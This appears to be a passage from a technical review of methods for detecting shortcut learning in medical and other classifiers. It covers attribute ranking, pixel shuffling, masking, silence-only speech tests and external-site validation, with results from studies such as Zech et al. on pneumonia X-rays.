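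A high score can mislead, though, because a network may infer the attribute from the illness. Suppose 80% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones have a tag in their records that leaves no trace in the image. A network that recognised cancer perfectly could then predict the tag with 80% accuracy. Pavlak and colleagues tested this by assigning made-up attributes to unaltered images. When the attributes were reasonably strongly linked to malignancy, networks predicted them well above chance.

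Their solution is to measure *conditional* mutual information, which accounts for the label:

CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

Here *Â* is the network's prediction of the attribute. The measure shows whether the prediction still contains information about the attribute among malignant lesions alone and among benign lesions alone. For the made-up attributes, every confidence interval included zero, so the correction worked.

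Pavlak and colleagues test whether a value is larger than chance would produce by repeatedly swapping the attribute between similar cases and recalculating the value. They count the attribute as detectable if the original value exceeds 95% of the recalculated ones. When they added random noise to some images, the test detected noise so weak that a network trained to find it reached an AUC of only 0.71.

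### Site classifiers after harmonisation

Developers often try to remove site artefacts by *harmonisation*, which adjusts scans from different sites to look alike. Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, tested whether simple harmonisation works for brain MRI. They used 1,880 scans from 41 sites, a database for detecting Parkinson disease, and trained a separate site classifier on each of three versions:

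- On the raw scans, after standard preparation such as removing the skull, the classifier identified the site with 85% accuracy.
- After histogram matching, which adjusts the distribution of brightness in each scan to that of a reference image, accuracy was still 85%.
- The third version removed brightness altogether. It recorded only how much each part of the brain had to stretch or shrink to fit a standard brain. The classifier still reached 54%.

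As a control, Souza and colleagues divided the same scans at random into ten artificial sites. Accuracy fell to about 10%, as expected by chance, so the real sites must have differed. Scanner type and disease status both contributed significantly to accuracy in all three versions, and age also contributed when the classifier had only shape. Some of the 54% accuracy may therefore reflect differences between the people at each site rather than the equipment.

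Evidence from another data set suggests that age, sex and diagnosis explain only a small part of such results. In *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*, Islam, García Cuenco and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,112 brain scans from 17 sites in an autism database. Predicting the site from the outline of the head alone gave a *balanced accuracy*, which weights every site equally regardless of size, of 0.73 to 0.86. This compares with 0.22 from age, sex and diagnosis together, and about 0.06 by chance.

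Souza and colleagues trained a new classifier for each version of the scans. Some researchers instead train one classifier on raw scans, apply it unchanged to the harmonised ones, and interpret a drop in accuracy as success. Islam and colleagues found that this test is unreliable. The unchanged classifier's balanced accuracy fell from 0.95 on raw scans to 0.25 on scans harmonised with a method called HACA3. A classifier trained on the harmonised scans reached 0.75, so they still contained much of the information about the site. Simply blurring the raw scans reduced the unchanged classifier's score to 0.07.

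When Islam and colleagues trained the same classifier from five random starting points, its balanced accuracy on one set of harmonised scans ranged from 0.13 to 0.59. A tester should therefore train several classifiers on the harmonised scans, and train others with the site labels shuffled to find the actual chance level.

*Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) warns that excessive harmonisation can remove meaningful biological differences while still achieving low site accuracy. So even if a newly trained classifier cannot identify the site, the tester also has to check whether the disease remains detectable.

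### When nobody recorded the attribute

The ranking can include only attributes that are in the records. A tester who suspects a particular missing attribute may still be able to measure it. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) measured sharpness and contrast in COVID-19 chest X-rays, both of which vary with a hospital's equipment and image processing.

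Zhang and colleagues took 46,894 normal chest X-rays from a single medical centre, labelled a random half "positive" and altered the sharpness of those images. Because none of the images showed disease, a network could separate the two halves only by sharpness. They trained another network to recognise contrast in the same way, and called the networks *shortcut detectives*.

Each detective had to pass two tests before use. The first used X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals over the same period. A detective had to score an AUC close to 0.5 there, to show that it was not responding to the disease. The detectives scored between 0.47 and 0.56. In the second test, Zhang and colleagues altered the sharpness or contrast of one group of images, and the detective had to separate the groups almost perfectly. All the detectives scored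 perfectly.

The researchers then applied the detectives to other collections. They also trained two COVID-19 models, one on the public COVIDx collection and one on the Henry Ford data. The table shows the AUCs. Those for the detectives come from one of the five network designs the researchers tried.

| Collection | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective | Model trained on COVIDx | Model trained on Henry Ford |
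|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 (internal) | – |
| Henry Ford | 0.56 | 0.48 | – | 0.78 (internal) |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| BIMCV (Spain) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC (several institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The detectives had never learned what COVID-19 looks like, yet they separated positive from negative cases in COVIDx quite well. The model trained on COVIDx scored perfectly on internal tests but did poorly everywhere else, while the Henry Ford model performed about equally well everywhere. This supports auditing before training, but two training sets are a small sample. The sets probably differed in more than sharpness and contrast, so other shortcuts may also have contributed to the COVIDx model's failure.

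Zhang and colleagues are slightly too generous in describing the last three collections as free of these shortcuts. By their rule, any AUC significantly different from 0.5 indicates a shortcut, and the AUC of 0.56 for contrast in the Spanish data meets that condition. The differences there are small, but the collections may also contain other artefacts that neither detective could identify.

### Ranking the attributes and choosing what to test

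Pavlak and colleagues applied their full procedure to HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 skin-lesion images from two sites. They removed repeated images of the same lesion, which left 7,387, and used malignancy as the label. All the attributes they examined were detectable. They ranked four by concern:

1. The source of the data.
2. The patient's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies how skin reacts to sunlight.
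3. The presence of a ruler.
4. The presence of ink markings on the skin.

The data source had the highest utility and detectability of the four. Rulers, the best-known shortcut in skin images, came third, so a tester who checked only for rulers would have missed the larger risk from the data source.

Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and the lesion's location on the body out of the ranking because these attributes are clinically relevant. They kept skin type in the ranking, which is debatable because fair skin is itself a risk factor for melanoma.

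Experiments with artificial artefacts support giving utility the most weight. Pavlak and colleagues compressed 1,000 of the images, choosing malignant lesions more often than benign ones, and trained networks to detect malignancy. They then tested the networks on a set in which the images of all the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones were compressed. As the compression's utility in the training data increased, the AUC on this set quickly fell below 0.5.

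Detectability helps to rank attributes of similar utility. In a further experiment with several kinds of artefact, the more detectable ones usually caused larger drops in AUC at the same level of utility, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. Comparing detectability across different levels of utility is less reliable, because measured detectability fell as utility rose. This is probably because an attribute closely tied to the label hardly varies among cases with the same label, which leaves little for the conditional measure to detect.

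In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of utility outside medicine. They assigned a particular JPEG compression setting to each category of everyday photographs and varied how often the photographs followed that assignment. When there was no link between setting and category, the setting was barely predictable from the trained network's representation. A stronger link made the setting easier to predict and the network's classifications more sensitive to compression. Strong links also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, although weak ones caused no noticeable loss.

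The networks also became better at encoding resizing and the make of camera, although Stojnić and colleagues had manipulated only compression. A tester who finds one highly ranked artefact should therefore also check for related traces. The ranking could miss combinations of attributes, because Pavlak and colleagues assess each attribute on its own. For example, two scanners might each have an average share of ill patients, while one scans mostly ill patients on a particular ward.

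When testing the trained model, the tester should start with attributes that have high utility and high detectability and that the model has no good reason to use. Attributes with almost no utility can wait, but the tester should repeat the audit after adding data from another hospital, because the new data may change their utility. Low detectability is reassuring only if the network used to measure it was powerful enough to find any trace of the attribute.

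Detectability is measured with a network trained specifically to find an attribute. A diagnostic network may learn something else, so a high rank does not show that it relies on that attribute. Souza and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, which showed that the site can be identified from brain scans but did not test whether a model for Parkinson disease would use that information.

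## Testing with the true signal removed

An audit can rank only cues that somebody recorded or thought to measure. To look for shortcuts without a list of cues, a tester can remove the intended signal and check how much performance remains. If a network still detects pneumonia in X-rays that no longer show the lungs, something else in the images predicts the label.

The tester can either train a new network on the altered cases or give them to the finished model. If a newly trained network scores above chance, the data contain another cue, though the original model may not rely on it. Testing the finished model comes closer to measuring what it relies on, but the altered cases look unlike anything in its training data, so it may score poorly only because they are unfamiliar. With either method, the tester has to check that the signal is gone and work out what score to expect without it.

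### Shuffling the contents of each case

The most general way to remove the signal is to scramble every case. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, using 13 data sets from 207,487 patients. The data included chest X-rays, CT scans, ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), lung sounds and hospital discharge summaries. They shuffled the pixels within each X-ray, the time points within each ECG, and the words in each summary, as well as the letters within each word.

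No expert can read a shuffled X-ray, but it has the same number of dark and bright pixels as the original, and those numbers depend partly on the scanner and its settings. For each data set, Ong Ly and colleagues trained one network on intact cases and another of the same design on shuffled ones. If there were no site artefacts, the second network should have an AUC of about 0.5. On average it reached 0.73, compared with 0.87 for the first.

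They used the two scores to estimate how well the ordinary model would perform at another hospital:

P_est = P_source − P_shuffled + 0.5

P_source is the ordinary model's internal AUC, and P_shuffled is the AUC of the model trained and tested on shuffled cases. The formula subtracts the shuffled model's full gain over chance. This assumes that the ordinary model used the same cues and that those cues would be useless elsewhere.

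For example, a network trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, had an internal AUC of 0.85, and the network trained on shuffled images reached 0.63. The estimate is therefore 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72, or 0.73 from unrounded values. When Ong Ly and colleagues tested the ordinary network on X-rays from Stanford Hospital, it scored 0.73.

The table shows this result and eight others.

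| Training data | External data | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimate | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays | US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Stanford X-rays | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Stanford X-rays | NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
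| Lung CT scans | Radiotherapy department | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs | Russian hospital | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | Jordanian hospital | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries | Toronto hospitals | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Ong Ly and colleagues report that the internal score was 0.20 too high on average, and the estimate 0.04 too low. The second figure slightly understates the estimate's typical error because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Ignoring direction, the estimate's average error was about 0.05, still much smaller than the internal score's. The close match for lung sounds is weak evidence, though, because the 95% confidence interval for the observed AUC runs from 0.38 to 0.81.

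Pooling data from two sources did not remove the problem. When Ong Ly and colleagues added the NIH X-rays to MIMIC-CXR, the shuffled AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.68, and the ordinary network's AUC at Stanford fell from 0.73 to 0.69. They suggest that a network trained on pooled data may first recognise the source of an image and then apply the shortcuts that work for that source.

### When the shuffling estimate is wrong

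The largest error was for ECGs, where the estimate was 0.18 too low. The shuffled network scored almost as well as the ordinary one, so the formula gave an estimate of almost no real signal. But shuffling an ECG preserves its range of voltages, and one of the two conditions in the test was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often raises the voltage. The shuffled network probably used some of this information. It reached 0.60 on shuffled ECGs from the other hospital, compared with an average of 0.52 for such tests across all the data.

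Brightness can carry information about disease in X-rays too. The pale pixels of an opacity, for example, remain after shuffling. Ong Ly and colleagues point to obesity, which raises the risk of an enlarged heart and may also change the overall brightness of the image. They consider it debatable whether a model should use such a cue.

For the models trained on Stanford data, the plain internal score was closer than the estimate to the actual scores at the other two sites. The internal score was 0.02 and 0.03 too high, while the estimate was 0.05 and 0.04 too low. One possible reason is that the ordinary network did not use everything the shuffled network had learned. Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that a network may rely on the true signal instead when it is easy to detect, as with a metal hip on a CT scan. A shortcut that scores 0.57 on its own may then add nothing to the ordinary model's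 score, but the formula still makes a deduction for it.

The external score also depends on which patients the other hospital treats. Ong Ly and colleagues found the NIH images consistently easier, possibly because the cases were less complex. The formula doesn't account for this, so even a perfect match between estimate and observation doesn't prove that shortcuts caused the whole drop.

An estimate can also be too high, because shuffling destroys any shortcut that depends on shape or position. *RoentMod* describes laterality markers as a well-established shortcut in chest X-rays. If only some images have a marker, the network may still detect its white pixels after shuffling. But if two hospitals' markers differ only in their lettering or position, shuffling removes the difference, and the tester has to swap the markers between images instead. The estimate can also be too high if the network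 is poorly trained on the shuffled images, since it may miss cues that the ordinary network uses.

Erukude (2024), in *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, proposes gentler alterations. One is to cut the image into tiles and shuffle them, which breaks up objects but preserves the fine texture inside each tile. Scanner noise can survive this, but so can some of the true signal, especially in large tiles. Another is to train a network only on small patches of blank background. Erukude describes an earlier comparison of object-recognition collections in which such patches were enough to beat chance on every collection tested. The effect was stronger for photographs taken under controlled conditions than for pictures gathered from the internet, so a uniform laboratory setup does not protect against shortcuts.

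### Hiding the lungs

A tester who knows where the intended signal is can remove that part and leave the rest intact. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained a separate network on each of five versions of the images:

- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
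- the image with a whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangle around the lungs

Masking a rectangle is stricter than blacking out only the lungs, which leaves their shape visible. The network trained on images with the rectangle masked still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for each of the five conditions in the study, with its lowest score for pneumonia.

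Chance is too low a standard here. Sourget and colleagues also trained simple models on the patient's birth year, the patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. These models reached 0.60 for pneumonia and between 0.70 and 0.77 for the other conditions. The networks scored higher for every condition, so the area outside the rectangle probably contains cues beyond those three.

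Sourget and colleagues then took the network trained on full images and tested it on the masked versions. Their preprint, *Mask of truth* (2024), reports that for pleural effusion the network scored 0.86 with the lungs removed, but only 0.47 with just the lungs visible, cut out along their outline. With the whole rectangle visible, it scored 0.91. The 0.47 may be low because the network had never seen lungs on a black background, so we can't conclude from it that the network ignored the lungs. An effusion also lies around the lungs, so cutting along their outline may have removed part of the true signal. The 0.86 is more worrying, though some of the effusion may have remained visible outside the outline.

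Sourget and colleagues gradually enlarged the black mask to see how far the useful cues extended. For most conditions, the biggest drop in AUC came only when the mask covered most of the image. For pneumonia, the AUC stayed above chance until the mask covered the whole image.

They also checked whether an expert could still find the disease. A radiology resident with five years of experience looked at 75 images, some of them masked. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are missing. This supports the view that the networks used cues that doctors do not, but the check was small and had only one reader. The resident also found many unmasked images hard to judge without knowing the direction of the X-ray.

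Masking can miss a shortcut inside the region of interest. Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors check such photographs for glaucoma by looking at the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The results showed no obvious sign of a shortcut. A network trained and tested on the disc alone reached an AUC of 0.78, while one trained without the disc reached 0.58, or 0.44 with a rectangular mask.

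They then changed the size of the visible area for only one group, either the healthy eyes or those with glaucoma. The smallest enlargement raised the AUC of the disc-only network to 1.0. The network was therefore sensitive to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. The result also shows that a mask can introduce a new shortcut if its size differs between ill and healthy patients.

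### Detecting Alzheimer's disease from silence

In speech recordings, the equivalent of hiding the lungs is to remove the speech. Liu, Feng and colleagues did this in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024), using the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection for detecting Alzheimer's from speech. In it, patients and healthy people describe the same picture to an interviewer.

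*Spontaneous speech feature analysis for alzheimer's disease screening* notes that Alzheimer's patients speak slowly and pause often. The silence in a recording therefore contains some real information about the disease. To remove it, Liu and colleagues joined the silent stretches of each recording into a single piece and ignored how long the pauses were. They trained a network on these pieces and compared it with networks trained on full recordings. They repeated the comparison on other data, including ADReSS and ADReSSo, two sets of Pitt recordings from which the organisers of research competitions had removed noise and differences in volume.

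| Recordings | Accuracy, full recording | Accuracy, silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, cleaned by Liu and colleagues | 82% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Mandarin recordings from Shanghai | 81% | 57.3% |

On the original Pitt recordings, the network did slightly better without speech than with it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to background noise and other features of the recording environment. The results on the Mandarin recordings make this explanation convincing. If the number or rhythm of the joined pauses had revealed the disease, the same method should have worked there too, but it did no better than always answering "healthy", which would be right for about 59% of that collection.

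Cleaning the sound lowered the accuracy on Pitt silence by more than 35 percentage points but barely changed the results for Mandarin. It therefore seems to have removed mainly the artefact and not the signs of disease. The remaining accuracy of 63.1% is above chance, since the Pitt recordings are split almost evenly between patients and controls. Some noise may have survived the cleaning, or the pauses may contain real signs of disease, such as breathing.

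Liu and colleagues also trained a network on the speech of patients and controls and tested it on the interviewers' voices. It identified the interviewee's diagnosis with 83.1% accuracy on the Pitt recordings and 64.1% on the Mandarin ones. Interviewers may speak differently to someone with dementia, but the gap between the two collections again suggests a fault in the Pitt recordings.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for the same problem in five other speech collections. They measured performance by the weighted F1-score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. They conclude that silence "frequently matched or exceeded" full recordings, but the results differ a good deal between collections:

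- **TORGO (dysarthria, a speech disorder).** Silence scored 0.82 to 0.90, depending on how the researchers converted the sound into numbers, and full recordings 0.72 to 0.87. This looks like the Pitt result, but TORGO has only 15 speakers, so the test set contained about three.
- **Neurovoz (Parkinson disease).** Silence scored 0.65 to 0.71, close to the 0.69 to 0.75 for full recordings. Noise reduction lowered the score for silence to between 0.48 and 0.62 and hardly affected full recordings. This suggests a recording artefact, even though the collection's protocol states that everybody was recorded with the same equipment in the same conditions.
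- **MDVR-KCL (Parkinson disease).** Silence scored only 0.46 to 0.59, far below the 0.74 to 0.87 for full recordings. After noise reduction, one of the three silence scores jumped from 0.52 to 0.87, which may be an accident of testing on about seven speakers.
- **DAIC-WOZ (depression).** Silence scored 0.66 to 0.74 and full recordings 0.66 to 0.75. However, about three quarters of the participants were not depressed, so a program that called everybody healthy would score about 0.66. The comparison says little about shortcuts because neither version did much better than that.

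The fifth collection, UCLASS, contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma predicted where each recording was made. Predictions from silence alone scored up to 0.89, so the recording room is detectable even without speech.

Jouaiti and Ma also tried to remove a suspected cue from TORGO. The most important features in their model related to loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. They adjusted all recordings to the same loudness, but the model still scored 0.92 on silence.

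### Predicting something the image cannot show

Masking and silence tests always leave some doubt about whether part of the true signal remained. A tester can avoid most of this doubt by keeping the images intact and choosing a label that should not be predictable from them. Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

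Eating beans has no plausible effect on a knee X-ray, so the networks must have used something associated with diet. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' institution, mentions differences in X-ray equipment and the markers of clinical sites. If people drink more beer near one clinic than near another, for example, recognising the clinic helps predict who drinks it. Some cues may also come from the patients. Men and women differ in their bones and drinking habits, so a network could have predicted beer drinking partly from sex.

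A tester can use the same method to judge a surprising claim. If a study reports that knee X-rays predict a new disease with an AUC of 0.70, the beer result shows that a network can reach such a score on these images without any medical connection. But the tester should not treat the beer AUC of 0.73 as a baseline to subtract from other scores, because beer may be more or less strongly linked to the clinics than the disease is.

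The researchers had only marginal success in removing the cues. Dartmouth Health reports that the networks picked up other patterns instead, and Hill says that a network prevented from learning one cue would learn another it had previously ignored. The networks could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. ZME Science adds that irrelevant patterns remained usable after extensive preprocessing and normalisation of the images. A developer who crops out a marker or evens out the brightness should therefore train a new network on the corrected images and run the test again.

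## Testing at sites the model has not seen

If a model relies on artefacts of its training sites, its score should fall when it is tested at other sites. But a fall can have other causes, and some shortcuts also work at new sites, so the score alone is not enough to tell whether the model uses a shortcut.

### Choosing a design

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical research, advises testers to decide first what will be new when the model goes into use, such as the patient, the device or the hospital, and to split the data accordingly.

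Before offering a finished model to other hospitals, a developer should run it, unchanged, on cases from at least one of them, though a single hospital is a small sample. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) cites the argument that passing one external test does not establish that a model generalises, so every hospital that adopts the model should test it again.

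The tester also has to check that the external cases were not in the training data. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) compared models that identify British animals in pictures from camera traps, which are automatic cameras triggered by movement or heat. Of 21,640 candidate test images from a citizen-science project, 1,039 were already in the training archive. Fergus removed every sequence of pictures that contained any of them.

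If the data come from several sites, the tester can leave out each site in turn, train on the others and test on the missing one. Each round produces a different model, so this design evaluates the training method rather than a single finished model. According to *Model validation in machine learning*, the design's estimates are very uncertain when there are few sites. The tester should report the score for every site, since an average can hide a failure at one of them. If a site's data were used to tune the model, for instance to decide when to stop training, that site no longer counts as unseen.

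Even if a model fails at a left-out site, the relationship it learned may still hold at some sites. *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (2026) used this design at 19 sites to test whether IQ predicts how much people move during a brain scan. Because average movement may differ between sites, the study treats poor predictions as evidence against a single rule for all sites, not as proof that IQ and movement are unrelated within each one.

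A hospital that builds a model only for itself can train on earlier patients and test on later ones. This shows whether the model stays accurate as conditions change over time, but it doesn't detect any shortcut that stays in place, as with the scanners at Mount Sinai.

Models can fail this test for other reasons. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) divided the pictures from each of 546 camera traps into periods of at least 30 days. They trained models on the earlier periods and tested them on the next one. In their detailed results for 20 cameras, a general species-recognition network averaged 75.8% accuracy without further training. Ordinary training on each camera's own earlier pictures lowered the average to 53.2%, while a better training method raised it to 82.2%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the difficulty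 to scarce, unbalanced training data and to changes in animals and backgrounds.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech et al., 2018) is the best-known early demonstration in medical imaging. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. Pneumonia was present in 1.2% of the NIH images, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

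Zech and colleagues trained networks of the same design on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both together. They kept each patient's images in the same split and used the Indiana images only for external testing. The table shows the AUCs.

| Training data | Internal test | NIH only | Mount Sinai only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
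| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The joint model scored 0.931 on a mixed test set from NIH and Mount Sinai, the two hospital systems it was trained on, but 0.815 at Indiana. A separate network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Ranking images by hospital system alone gave a score of 0.861 on the mixed test set.

The joint model's scores within each system explain much of the gap. Compared with the model trained only at each site, it did about as well at Mount Sinai and slightly worse at the NIH. But the mixed test set also includes pairs of patients from different systems. In almost three quarters of its pairs, the ill patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. The published figures imply that the joint model ranked about 98% of cross-system pairs correctly. Some of those pairs may be easy for medical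 reasons, since many Mount Sinai patients were very sick, but recognising the hospital would be enough to rank most of them correctly.

The joint model therefore detected pneumonia about as well in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815, as it did within Mount Sinai. The 0.931 was misleadingly high. A tester can discover this kind of inflation before finding any external data by calculating the AUC separately for each training site.

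Even an AUC of 0.815 can be a poor result in practice. To find 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases at Indiana, the joint model had to flag 77% of the X-rays without pneumonia. Zech and colleagues also chose a new decision threshold for each test set, which a hospital could do only if it already had labelled cases of its own.

The internal score was significantly higher than the external score in three of five comparisons. The other two were at Indiana, which had only 39 cases, too few for a precise estimate. The joint model's 95% confidence interval there ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

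### Varying only the difference in prevalence

The three hospital systems differed in many ways, so the main comparison could not show that the gap in prevalence had caused the inflated score. Zech and colleagues therefore created five groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and men and women had it equally often. The groups differed only in how the cases were divided between the two systems.

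The table's third column gives the AUC from ranking by hospital alone, calculated with the first section's formula for two equally large hospitals. The last two columns give the network's observed AUCs.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone | Internal test | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
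| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the internal and external scores almost matched. The internal score rose as the difference in prevalence grew, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. Sicker patients at Mount Sinai cannot explain the rise, because it also occurred when nearly all the cases came from the NIH.

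The experiment is less conclusive about harm at new hospitals. Networks trained on the four unequal groups all scored lower at Indiana than the one trained on the balanced group, but the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.552 to 0.730 for the first row and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced group). The groups also differed in more than prevalence. In the first row, about 990 of the 1,000 patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, so the network learned what pneumonia looks like almost entirely from that hospital's patients and labels.

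Any tester with enough data from two sites can repeat this experiment. If the internal score rises with the imbalance while the external score does not, the model is probably using the identity of the site to make its predictions.

### Adding outside cases to a screening programme

Developers often try to make a model more robust by adding data from other places. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mammograms from 5,997 screening cases in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. Because suspicious findings are rare in screening, the researchers added abnormal cases from CBIS-DDSM, the film collection described earlier, and CMMD, the Chinese one. Neither collection contains normal screening exams.

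They prepared all the images in the same way. They also took a network pre-trained on mammograms, kept it fixed, and trained only a final layer to separate normal images from suspicious ones. The test set was always the same 20% of the Newfoundland patients, so only the training data changed:

| Training data | AUC on Newfoundland test set | Share of suspicious images found |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | 66% |
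| With CMMD cases | 0.644 | 55% |
| With CBIS-DDSM cases | 0.640 | 55% |
| With both | 0.620 | 53% |

The shares in the last column use one decision threshold, chosen on the Newfoundland-only model. All three drops in AUC were statistically significant, but the test treated several views of the same woman as independent, which the researchers acknowledge somewhat overstates the certainty.

Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues then trained a final layer on the same fixed network to identify which collection an image came from, and it achieved an average AUC of 0.9998. In the mixed training data, every image from outside Newfoundland was abnormal, so recognising where such an image came from was enough to label it correctly. The researchers conclude that the added cases shifted the model towards detecting an image's source instead of disease.

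This explanation is plausible, but the study's results don't fully support it. The near-perfect AUC shows that the network encodes an image's origin, but doesn't show that the screening model relies on it. In a further experiment, the researchers added outside abnormal cases to the test set and still took all the normal ones from Newfoundland. A model that flagged images because of their outside origin should have scored very well on this test set, yet the AUCs were only 0.648 to 0.653. The outside cases may instead have trained the final layer to detect signs that don't help much with the subtler findings in screening. That explanation has difficulties too, since such a model should have easily detected obvious tumours in the test set.

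The study shows that more data can make a model worse at its own site. Pooling data did not clearly hurt performance in the pneumonia study, where the joint model scored highest at Indiana, although the intervals there were wide. Both hospital systems used for training in that study supplied healthy as well as ill patients. A developer who adds abnormal cases from a new hospital should therefore try to add normal cases from the same hospital.

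### Animals at new camera locations

Camera traps offer a similar test outside medicine. A camera stays in one place, so its pictures share a background, and each location has its own mix of species. Knowing the location therefore helps predict the animal.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained networks on pictures from ten locations, tested them at those ten and at nine new ones, and reserved one location for tuning. At the familiar locations, they trained on pictures from even days and tested on pictures from odd days. Splitting at a single date would have added seasonal changes in plants and animals to the comparison.

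For whole pictures, the error rate was 19.1% at familiar locations and 41.0% at new ones. For pictures cropped to the animal, it was 8.1% and 19.6%. Cropping removed much of the background and more than halved the errors, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Reliance on the background is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lighting, camera angle and distance to the animal can also differ between locations. Beery and colleagues think the mix of species probably does not explain the gap, because it was similar overall in the two groups of locations.

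Newer networks have reduced the gap but not closed it. *WildIng* (2026) reports results on cropped pictures from the same collection. WildCLIP, a network adapted to camera-trap pictures, was 91.7% accurate at familiar locations and 84.5% accurate at new ones. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 67.2% for a simple classifier trained on the representation of CLIP, a general network for images and text.

In the same study, CLIP without any training on these cameras scored 39.1% on pictures from the locations used to train the other networks and 34.7% on pictures from new locations. This version of CLIP had not been trained on either group, so the new locations must have been somewhat harder in themselves. That may also explain part of the drop for the trained networks.

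### Finding the cause of a drop

A model may perform worse at a new site because the patients there are different. All the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients, while most of those from Mount Sinai were portable scans of inpatients. The average age was 63 at Mount Sinai, 50 at Indiana and 47 at the NIH. *MammoClean* (2025) found substantial differences in breast density and in the share of abnormal cases between three mammography collections. A tester should compare age, severity and the mix of diagnoses before attributing a drop in performance to a shortcut.

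Another check is to compare the model with one trained at the new site. At the NIH, the Mount Sinai model scored 0.717, which was 0.085 below its internal score. But the NIH's own model scored only 0.750 on the same images, so more than half of that drop could reflect harder cases or poorer labels. The NIH model scored only 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, but it was 0.107 behind Mount Sinai's own model, so the drop understated how badly it transferred. This comparison is imperfect because a local model may use local shortcuts, and Mount Sinai had about ten times as many pneumonia images as the NIH.

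Sites can also use different rules for labeling. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two systems used. To check the effect of this difference, the tester can have the same experts label a sample from each site under one written rule, without telling them where the images came from, and then recalculate the scores.

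To check whether poor image quality explains a drop in score at the external site, the tester can reduce the resolution or contrast of internal images to match the external ones. If the score on the altered images falls by a similar amount, image quality may be the cause. Experts can also read images from both sites. If they too make more errors at the external site, the cases there are probably harder.

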